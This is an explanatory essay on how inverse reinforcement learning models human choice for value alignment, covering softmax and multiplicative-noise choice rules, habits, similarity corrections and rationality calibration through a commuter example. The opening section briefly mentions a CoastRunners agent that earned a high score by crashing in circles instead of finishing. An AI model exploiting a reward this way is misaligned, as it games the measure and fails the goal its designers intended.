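# Modelling imperfectly rational humans for value alignment: habits, noisy choice and social norms in one human policy

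## Why inferring values from behaviour requires a model of human choice

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with what people want. One approach is to describe what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a numerical value to situations or actions. Reward functions are hard to write correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because crashing round in circles earned it a high score. For a task like scrambling an egg, it is unclear what reward function the programmer should even try to write.

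The other approach is to infer the reward function from what people do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.) *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem on the assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal, so that whatever the person did was the best option by their own values, but people often choose worse options.

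Suppose an observer watches someone drive to work. The person may like driving, or they may have meant to cycle and picked up the car keys by mistake while half asleep. They may drive out of habit after doing it every day for ten years, or because everyone at their office drives and a bicycle would look eccentric. The observer sees the same action in each case, so inferring the person's values from it requires a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. That model is the human policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.

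### States, actions, rewards and action values

The usual framework for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a sequence of time steps. At each step the person is in a state *s*, which includes everything about the past and present that affects what happens next. The person takes an action *a*, which can be as small as a muscle twitch or as large as going to graduate school. They receive a reward *r(s, a)*, a single number, and move to a new state *s′*, which is often determined partly by chance.

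Later rewards matter too, though usually less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward today.

The action value *Q(s, a)* is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action *a* now, including its later consequences. If each action leads to one known next state, Q obeys a short equation, the Bellman equation:

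Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The "max" picks out the best action *a′* available in the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the next state is uncertain, the last term becomes an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, even though Q appears on both sides, and that one can reach it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

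This version of Q is calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Someone who chooses imperfectly today will presumably do so tomorrow too, and some models include those later imperfect choices in Q.

The running example is a commuter who can cycle, take the bus or drive each morning, with action values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows one way those values could arise, with γ = 0.9.

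| Action | Reward from the trip itself | Value of the situation it leads to | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Bus | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Drive | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4 |

The commuter has driven for years, even though driving is the worst choice by their own reward function and cycling is clearly the best. The drive itself is slightly more pleasant than the other trips, but cycling has later benefits, such as better health and more money left at the end of the month.

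### Where the human policy enters the inference

The observer does not know the Q values. All the observer has is a record of states and actions, *s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂* and so on up to some last step *T*. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function *R* that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the person's choice at each step depends only on the current state, the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per choice:

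L(R) = π(a₁ | s₁, R) × π(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × π(a_T | s_T, R)

Here π(a | s, R) is the human policy, the probability that a person with reward function *R* takes action *a* in state *s*, and L(R) is the likelihood of *R*. The full likelihood would also include the probabilities of the world moving from one state to the next, but those do not depend on *R*, so they do not affect which *R* has the highest likelihood.

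Researchers choose a candidate reward function R, solve the Bellman equation for its Q values, and use the human policy to turn those values into choice probabilities. They multiply the probabilities of the recorded actions to get L(R), then adjust the candidate to increase it. In practice, they maximise the logarithm of L(R), which turns the product into a sum and reaches its maximum at the same R. The method works for any sort of goal. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective to infer the goals of payment fraudsters.

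A single best-fitting reward function can give a false sense of certainty. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed computing a probability for every candidate instead. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate *R* given the record is proportional to L(R) times P(R), where L(R) is the probability of the record given *R*, and P(R) is how plausible the observer found *R* before seeing the record.

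In both versions, the reward function is connected to the data only through the human policy π. If the observer assumes a different policy, the same record of the same person's behaviour supports a different reward function. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe this in engineering terms. A forward model predicts actions from goals, and an inverse model uses the forward model to infer goals from actions.

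An observer can learn part of the human policy π from the data by leaving a few of its parameters open and estimating them together with the reward. But the general form of π has to come from somewhere other than the data. As Armstrong and Mindermann prove, behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function if the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans.

A commuter who considered only the trip itself would compare 0.35, 0.33 and 0.40, and would drive. Driving therefore fits the reward function in the table combined with no foresight, but it equally fits a different reward function that does favour cars, combined with perfect foresight. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start from this ambiguity and conclude that inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the person plans.

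### What perfect rationality makes of the commuter

The simplest human policy is perfect rationality: the person takes the action with the highest Q with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0. For the commuter that means

π(cycle) = 1, π(bus) = 0, π(drive) = 0.

Each morning of driving in the commuter's record contributes a factor of 0 to the likelihood, so L(R) = 0 for the reward function the commuter actually has. One morning of driving among a thousand of cycling would be enough, because a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. The posterior probability is then also zero, whatever the prior. The observer therefore has to reject the true reward function and keep only candidates on which driving is at least as good as the alternatives.

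Two people in what looks like the same situation often act differently, and a model that allows only one action per situation cannot account for the difference. Rawat and Rust call this the problem of statistical degeneracy.

Economists working on dynamic discrete choice faced this problem in the 1980s, more than a decade before inverse reinforcement learning had a name. They assumed that people are perfectly rational but that the researcher can't observe everything that affects their choices. The commuter may have a sore knee or a parcel to carry one morning, and these private influences change the value of each option in ways that look random to the researcher. Computer scientists have mostly modelled the choice itself as random. Under a common assumption about how the private influences are distributed, both approaches give the same formula, softmax choice, in which better actions are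 more likely but not certain.

The economists' work also gives a good reason to infer the reward function instead of just learning to predict that this person drives. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour is almost no guide to what would happen under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate what those owners want, and then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. A record of who drives what would not have been enough for that calculation. In the slides for a paper on preference learning, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman make the same distinction more abstractly, describing the reward function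 as an enduring cause and the policy as one of its contingent effects. An AI assistant that copied the commuter's policy would warm up the car every morning, whether or not driving still served the commuter's goals.

### Why random error is not enough

Once a human policy leaves some room for error, no action has probability zero, so inference no longer breaks down immediately. But the commuter makes the same "mistake" of driving every day, which does not look like random error. If the errors were random, the commuter would cycle most mornings and take the bus on some.

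A model can predict someone's behaviour well and still misread their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats departures from the optimum as noise will predict the next cigarette very well, but it will also infer that the person values smoking.

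Evans and colleagues tested their model on a small grid of streets with places to eat. Over three trips, a character ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model with only random error infers that the character prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Evans and colleagues' model also allowed for the possibility that the character discounts the future in a way that makes nearby temptations hard to resist. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the character preferring the café. This reverses the conclusion, though the probability is not far above even odds, as one would expect from three trips.

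They also showed 120 people related scenes, after earlier episodes in which the character had gone to the café. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that said the character had given in to temptation or avoided it. This is evidence about how people interpret one another's behaviour, but it can't show that the interpretation is correct, since a character on a grid has no real preferences to check against.

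Kim and colleagues studied real choices, recording 52 people crossing a simulated road and reanalysing data from 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan all the way to the end of the task. Their version limits how far ahead people explicitly add up rewards and lets that distance change with the situation. On episodes held back from training, the share of actions the model predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 for the pedestrians and from 0.629 to 0.718 for the drivers. The inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method. In these tasks, the better account of planning mainly improved predictions of what people do and changed the estimate of what they want much less, so the two may not always improve together.

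Ho and Griffiths explain why adding every known human failing to the model is less useful than it sounds. Psychologists have documented many biases, but each is tied to particular situations, and it is hard to know which will dominate in a new one. The assumption of perfect rationality applies everywhere but is often wrong. A workable human policy has to fall between these extremes, with a few components general enough to carry over to new settings.

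Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model a person as acting from habit with some probability and otherwise making a noisy, goal-directed choice. Social norms enter the model through the habits and through what the person expects others to do. They designed the model for an AI system that deliberately avoids guessing anyone's actual goals, so the paper specifies a form for the human policy but does not test whether values can be recovered with it.

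The combined human policy starts from that form and adds terms for fixed leanings and social pressure to the choice rule. Softmax choice models the deliberate part, in which the commuter compares the three Q values and usually picks a good option. The habit policy, π0, is the distribution of actions the commuter takes by default, without weighing their consequences, and the habit weight, ν, is the probability that a given morning's choice comes from it. A bias term, b(a), raises or lowers an action's score in the choice rule regardless of its consequences, as when the commuter simply leans towards the car. A social-pressure term, n(a), adjusts the score for the influence of other people's behaviour or approval, as when everyone else at the office drives.

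## Softmax choice: better actions are more likely, not certain

The deliberate part of the combined human policy is softmax choice. A person who chooses this way takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over every action *b* available in state *s*, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. With β = 5, the commuter's exponentials are exp(4) = 54.6 for cycling, exp(3) = 20.1 for the bus and exp(2) = 7.4 for driving. Dividing each by their sum, 82.1, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

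| β | Cycle (Q = 0.8) | Bus (Q = 0.6) | Drive (Q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

At β = 0 the commuter picks at random, and as β grows the choice approaches perfect rationality. Only differences between Q values matter, since adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every Q value has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot separate β from the scale of the reward.

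The exponential may look arbitrary, but two quite different assumptions about choice both lead to it.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If the commuter is seven times as likely to cycle as to drive when the buses are running, that ratio stays the same during a bus strike.

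Suppose every option has at least some chance. Take one of them as a reference, say driving, and let *v(a)* be the odds of choosing *a* against driving when all the options are available. At β = 5, *v* is 7.4 for cycling, 2.7 for the bus and 1 for driving. By the axiom, the same odds hold in any smaller set of options, so the probabilities in that set must be proportional to *v*. They also have to add up to 1, which leaves only one possibility:

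P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

During the strike, the probability of cycling rises from 0.67 to 0.88 and that of driving from 0.09 to 0.12, but cycling remains 7.4 times as likely as driving.

To connect *v* to the action values, suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their Q values. The odds of cycling against driving are the odds of cycling against the bus multiplied by the odds of the bus against driving, while the differences in value add. A function that turns sums into products must be exponential, leaving aside some mathematical oddities, so *v(a)* = exp(βQ(a)) and the result is softmax. If the odds depended on ratios of values instead, *v* would be a power of Q and the result would be multiplicative-noise choice.

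Luce's axiom is hard to check because his original result requires choice data for every possible set of options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that most experiments and surveys cannot collect that much data.

### Value plus noise

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1973 by adding a private influence ε(a), such as the sore knee or the parcel, to each option's value Q(a). The person takes the option with the highest total.

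Softmax follows if the private influences are independent and each has an extreme-value distribution, also called a Gumbel or double exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the probability that ε is below *x* is exp(−exp(−βx)), up to a constant shift that affects all options equally. Suppose the influence on option *a* comes out at *x*. Option *a* then wins if the influence on every other option *b* is below x + Q(a) − Q(b). Multiplying those probabilities together and averaging over *x* gives

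P(a) = ∫ β exp(−βx) · exp(−S · exp(−βx)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(β(Q(b) − Q(a)))

and 1/S is the softmax probability of *a*. In this derivation β measures how small the noise is. At β = 5 the private influences have a standard deviation of about 0.26, slightly more than the gap of 0.2 between cycling and the bus, which is why the commuter so often takes the bus.

Psychologists had long used Louis Thurstone's similar model, which has normally distributed noise. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with showing that Thurstone's model becomes equivalent to Luce's axiom if the noise is double exponential. Yellott also proved that other distributions give this equivalence if people only ever choose between two options, so data from such choices cannot confirm that the noise is double exponential.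 Double exponential noise is popular in large part because it is convenient. Rawat and Rust explain that normally distributed noise gives no simple formula for the choice probabilities and takes far more computation.

### Choices that lead to further choices

In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of choices, with fresh private influences at every step. The maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation then becomes a smoother function, and the result is the soft Bellman equation (again for actions that lead to one known next state):

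Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (1/β) · log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))

If the commuter will face the same three options tomorrow, the last part of the formula gives that choice a value of log(82.1)/5, or about 0.88, before discounting. The best single option is worth only 0.8. The extra 0.08 arises because the commuter will know about any sore knee tomorrow and can take the bus when that is better.

This valuation makes sense only if the noise is private information. If it is error, tomorrow's choice is worth less than 0.8, because the commuter will sometimes get it wrong. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses Q values that account for the person's future mistakes. Under that method, tomorrow's choice is worth about 0.72, the average of the three Q values weighted by the choice probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method applies softmax to the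 ordinary Q values, so it uses 0.8, which assumes the commuter makes no mistakes after today.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft Bellman equation another way, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in papers from 2008 and 2010. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time, cost and exercise. The observer first totals each feature over the person's recorded behaviour. Many policies would produce the same totals on average, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ π log π, a measure of randomness. They argue that this policy assumes the least beyond the data.

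The solution to this problem is a softmax policy, with Q values that obey the soft Bellman equation. To find the feature weights, the algorithm

1. guesses a set of weights and solves the soft Bellman equation for the Q values,
2. computes how much of each feature a softmax chooser with those values would collect,
3. raises the weight of any feature the real person collected more of, lowers the others, and starts again.

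For example, if the commuter's record contains more exercise than the model predicts, the weight on exercise goes up. When the totals match, the weights also maximise the likelihood L(R) under softmax choice, so the entropy and likelihood arguments lead to the same weights.

The 2008 version was biased towards risky behaviour because it measured the randomness of whole sequences of events, including chance events in the world. The 2010 version measured only the randomness in the person's choices. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with neural networks and scaled the approach up. In 2024 a team at Google fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved a measure of overall route quality by 16 to 24%. In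 2026 Lee, Sudhir and Wang used a later form of the method to study readers of serialised fiction, and included the text of each chapter in the state.

### Whether the noise is error

If the commuter drives on 9% of mornings, the economists' interpretation is that driving was the best choice on those mornings, so a helpful assistant would have had the car ready. But the commuter may have driven by mistake, in which case a helpful assistant might have mentioned the bicycle.

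Rawat and Rust explain that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats noise in people's choices as a failure to optimise. They say the maximum-entropy literature gives people a direct preference for randomising, and object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

A more natural explanation is that choosing well takes mental effort. Cundy and Filan cite work by Ortega and Braun on a person who starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy for working out which is best. Softmax is the best policy available to that person, and β reflects how much energy they can use. On this account, the commuter still makes errors, but avoiding them would take more mental effort.

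Some evidence suggests that part of the noise comes from the person. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) point to well-documented randomness in how neurons respond to stimuli. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, note that psychologists and experimental economists use choice probabilities to describe variability within a single individual. These papers don't establish how much of a commuter's variation comes from neural randomness and how much from reasons such as sore knees. An AI system that assumes all the variation comes from one source will sometimes correct a choice that was right, or help with one that was wrong.

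### Duplicated options

Suppose the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, but the observer's model lists red and blue buses as separate options, each with Q = 0.6. At β = 5, the predicted probability of cycling falls from 0.67 to 0.53, and the combined probability of taking a bus rises from 0.24 to 0.39.

The problem comes from Luce's axiom, which requires the odds of cycling against taking the red bus to stay the same when the blue bus is added. The blue bus therefore takes probability from cycling as well as from the red bus. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. Cundy and Filan cite him for the claim that softmax violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but softmax satisfies that principle exactly in Luce's sense, and the principle causes the problem.

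An analyst can merge two identical buses by hand. A robot reaching for a mug has a continuum of possible movements, most of them very similar to many others, and there is no obvious way to list the distinct ones. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ similarity(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning a whole path or movement, and R(ξ) is its total reward. For continuous movements, the sum becomes an integral. Similarity is highest for trajectories with identical features and decreases as their features diverge. The red and blue buses each have a total similarity of 2, so each gets half its former weight, which restores the commuter's original probabilities.

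Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 77 people recruited online, who chose paths across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a path to the left of the obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group, of 37 people, could also choose from two more right-hand paths similar to the first. Softmax predicts that the share going left will drop to 23%, and LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. With only 37 people in the second group, this is decent evidence against softmax but much weaker evidence that LESS is exactly right.

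The correction also affects what a robot infers. A demonstration that resembles many other possible movements gets a low softmax probability under any reward function that favours it, because the similar movements also score well. The robot therefore learns too little from it, and too much from unusual demonstrations. In simulations, inference was more accurate when it used the same model, LESS or softmax, that the simulated people followed. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent answers than softmax across different random samples of alternative movements in two of the three tasks. When all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled, softmax was more consistent.

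The version of the Bellman equation also matters here. Suppose a cyclist can go left along a single road, or right to a junction where three equally good roads begin. Softmax with ordinary Q values gives left and right a probability of one half each. With the soft Bellman equation and no discounting, the junction is worth more because it leads to more options, so each of the four routes gets a probability of one quarter. Rawat and Rust count the first result as a defect of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, called label bias, because routes with equal rewards get unequal probabilities. People in the grid experiment chose the equivalent of the left road closer to half the time than a quarter of the time.

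Similarity can also make a choice easier. If two buses are identical except that one costs slightly more, nearly everyone will take the cheaper one. With Q values of 0.60 and 0.58, softmax at β = 5 gives the cheaper bus only a 52% chance, and LESS does no better because it scales both buses down equally. In the model that He and Natenzon study, the difference in value is divided by the distance between the options, so a small difference between near-identical options can be decisive.

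### Repeated mistakes

Softmax treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. At β = 5, the probability that the commuter drives five mornings in a row is 0.09⁵, or about six in a million. Even after five such mornings, the model still gives driving a 9% chance on the sixth. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses an almost identical example, in which a person takes the longer route to work four days in a row and the model still assigns a high probability to the shorter one on the fifth.

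Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) proposed applying softmax to whole policies instead of single actions or trajectories. A policy π gets a probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps it, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which one.

A simplified version with three policies shows the effect. Suppose the commuter is a cyclist, a bus passenger or a driver, with prior probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and travels in their usual way on 90% of mornings and in each of the other two ways on 5%. Before seeing the commuter travel, the observer assigns a probability of 0.13 to them driving the next morning. This rises to 0.59 after the observer sees them drive once, and to 0.87 after a second morning of driving.

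This also matters for inferring values. A rival to the commuter's true reward function might swap the values of cycling and driving. Under ordinary softmax, each morning of driving favours this rival by 7.4 to 1, so after five mornings the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against the true function. If the commuter chose a policy once and sticks to it, all five mornings reflect that one choice, and the odds stay at or below 7.4 to 1 however many mornings the commuter drives.

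Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchen layouts. There are far too many possible policies to list, so they trained a neural network to generate them in roughly the right proportions. Ordinary softmax predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy model adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes and predicted nearly as well as a model trained on a large set of recordings of human play.

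The reward in Overcooked is known, since everyone is trying to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expected better prediction to lead to better inference of unknown rewards, but left that for future work. The model also doesn't explain why people repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan mention consistent biases, muscle memory and limited computation as possible causes. An observer who wants to know whether the commuter would welcome a change would need to distinguish between these.

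### One β for every task

People are more reliable at some tasks than others. Choosing the better of two routes on a map, for example, is easier than steering a vehicle along the best one. Researchers have often used the same β for both, or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines how much this matters.

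They studied three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway along its path. The robot moved on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the unknown reward function gave each of four colours a value. To estimate β, they first gave a simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the estimate to infer a new reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1, and nearly matched the true β.

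Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it, because an observer who overestimates β treats slips as deliberate. In the commuter example, a single morning of driving favours the rival reward function by 1.5 to 1 if the observer assumes β = 1, by 7.4 to 1 at β = 5, and by almost 3,000 to 1 at β = 20. Ghosal and colleagues prove that whenever the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β increases. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones for any finite β, and too low a value only leaves the observer less certain. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is unknown.

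That advice has limits. Assuming too low a β did little harm to the behaviour of an agent trained on the inferred reward, but it made the reward values less accurate. It can also lead a robot to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, people were very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for every kind of feedback learned less because it underrated the comparisons. Even when β is the same for all kinds of feedback, the best question depends on its value. Comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, and demonstrations were more informative when they were more rational.

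Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. They made demonstrations hard on purpose by using a marker that moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β for each function using data from the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The sample is very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if β differs between tasks.

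Fitting β can partly make up for systematic biases. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to intense experiences, the loss from acting on the inferred reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1, was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help for simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen next, because no single level of noise reproduces choices that follow from a wrong belief.

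Researchers have since adjusted β to account for biased human feedback to language models, but in August 2026 Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on the wider problem of inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational. They also found little on whether such people choose poorly because they cannot optimise or because they hold mistaken beliefs. One exception is a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, which attributes suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about which serves win. They could separate beliefs from values because they could safely assume that a professional server wants to win the game. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration also relies on knowing people's values, since they told people which colours to value before measuring how well they pursued them. The same calibration can't be done for the commuter, because nobody can assign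 them a known set of values before observing how they travel to work.

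## Multiplicative noise: choices that depend on ratios of values

Multiplicative-noise choice depends on the ratios of action values, not on their differences as softmax choice does. As in McFadden's model, the person chooses the option whose value is highest after random noise is applied, but here the noise multiplies the value instead of adding to it.

### Deriving the power rule

Let the total for action *a* be its value times a random error:

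U(a) = Q(a) · ε(a)

*Joint Location and Cost Planning in Maximum Capture Facility Location* (2022), which applies this model to decisions about where to site facilities, requires both factors to be positive so that their logarithms exist. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log U(a) = log Q(a) + log ε(a)

The option with the largest U also has the largest log U, so this is the additive model again with log Q in place of Q. If the logarithms of the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution from the previous section, with κ in place of β, the result is softmax choice applied to log Q:

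P(a) = exp(κ log Q(a)) / Σ exp(κ log Q(b)) = Q(a)^κ / Σ Q(b)^κ

At κ = 0 the choice is random, at κ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the values, and as κ grows the person almost always chooses the best option. With κ = 3, the commuter's weights are 0.8³ = 0.512 for cycling, 0.6³ = 0.216 for the bus and 0.4³ = 0.064 for driving. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, close to those softmax gives at β = 5. A typical error at κ = 3 multiplies or divides an option's value by about 1.5. Cycling is worth only 1.33 times as much as the bus, so these errors often lead the commuter to take the bus.

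Transport researchers usually work with costs, such as time and money, which make every value negative. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, therefore use a mirrored form. Write C(a) for the size of the negative value. The person picks the option with the smallest cost after the random error has multiplied it, and the same steps lead to

P(a) = C(a)^(−κ) / Σ C(b)^(−κ)

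Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 20, and nothing else matters. At κ = 3, a person is 8 times as likely to choose the shorter route as the longer one, which gives it a probability of 89%. If both routes also include the same hour on a motorway, the times become 70 and 80 minutes and the probability falls to 60%. Softmax gives the same probability in both cases, because the difference is still 10 minutes.

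The power rule still satisfies Luce's axiom, so it doesn't solve the problem of duplicated options. Listing red and blue buses separately lowers the commuter's probability of cycling from 0.65 to 0.51.

### Changing the scale and moving the zero

Doubling all the values multiplies every weight in the power rule, and therefore their sum, by 2^κ, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant to all the values usually changes them. The table compares the two rules, with probabilities in the order cycle, bus, drive.

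| Change to the values | New values | Power rule, κ = 3 | Softmax, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Double each | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Add 1 to each | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Subtract 1 from each | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0.86, 0.11, 0.03 (mirrored form) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Fosgerau and Bierlaire use the multiplicative model mainly because people differ in scale. In an additive model, a traveller with twice as much noise looks like someone who cares half as much about time, money and everything else. In the multiplicative model, each person's scale factor multiplies the totals of all their options. This never changes which total is highest, so researchers can pool many people's choices without estimating the factor.

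Scale invariance is less clearly an advantage when the stakes really differ. The power rule predicts that people will err as often when choosing a house as when choosing a sandwich, provided the ratios between the options' values are the same. If avoiding errors takes mental effort, people should take more care over the house, and softmax with a fixed β predicts fewer errors there.

Using the wrong rule also distorts the inferred values. Suppose the commuter follows the power rule at κ = 3 and the observer assumes softmax at β = 5. With enough data, the observer will infer a gap of 0.17 between cycling and the bus and 0.24 between the bus and driving, although both gaps are 0.2. The distortion is much worse near zero, where options worth 0.01 and 0.02 would seem as far apart as options worth 0.4 and 0.8.

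### Evidence from travel surveys

Fosgerau and Bierlaire compared additive and multiplicative noise on surveys in which people chose between hypothetical trips. In the Danish train survey, for example, each choice was between two routes that differed in cost, time on board, number of changes and other features. The table shows how much the log-likelihood rose when they replaced additive noise with multiplicative noise. Wherever the report lists parameter counts, the two versions have the same number.

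| Survey | People | Choices | Gain, same tastes for everyone | Gain, tastes vary between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish train | 523 | 3,455 | 172 | 225 |
| Danish bus | 1,148 | 7,751 | 297 | 317 |
| Danish car | 1,585 | 8,589 | 766 | 859 |
| Swiss rail | 389 | 3,501 | −8 | 26 |

The largest gains are statistically impressive but improve predictions only modestly. In the car survey, with tastes assumed to be uniform, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. Still, in all three Danish surveys the simplest multiplicative model fitted better than the most elaborate additive one, which included income and unexplained differences in taste. In the Swiss rail survey, the additive model fitted slightly better until the models allowed tastes to vary.

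A third dataset covered choices between an ordinary train, a car and Swissmetro, a planned high-speed train. Fosgerau and Bierlaire fitted 16 variants of each model, and the multiplicative model did better in ten. The additive model did better in the other six, all of which let the weight on travel time depend on characteristics such as commuting or holding a rail pass. It led by 15 to 31 points in five of them. It led by 297 in the sixth, probably because the multiplicative model's fit failed. That model had scored 272 points higher without the extra coefficients, and adding coefficients should never make the best fit worse.

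This pattern suggests that part of the multiplicative model's advantage comes from differences between people, and that an additive model can match it by including those differences directly. *Discrete choice models with multiplicative error terms* (2009), the journal version of the work, offers another explanation, that people sometimes compare relative differences instead of absolute ones. The second explanation would matter more to an observer learning one commuter's values from that person's own record, but a better fit on pooled data can't distinguish between the two. The comparisons also measured fit on the data used for estimation, and the trips were hypothetical. Fosgerau and Bierlaire suspect that people in surveys may read the numbers relative to one another.

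The form of the noise strongly affected the travellers' estimated preferences. In the Danish train survey with uniform tastes, modelling the noise as multiplicative instead of additive lowered the estimated money value of time on board from 1.55 to 0.78 in the survey's units, and the estimated cost of changing trains from 36.1 to 5.2. Nobody knows the travellers' true values, but a planner who relied on the additive estimates would spend far more on avoiding changes than one who used the multiplicative estimates.

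### Other evidence on relative differences

Multiplicative errors should grow in proportion to whatever people are judging. Smits, Pel and colleagues (2018) examined this for travel times in *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets*. With multiplicative errors, a trip four times as long would have four times the spread of errors. If a long trip were instead like a chain of independent short ones, the errors would partly cancel and the spread would only double.

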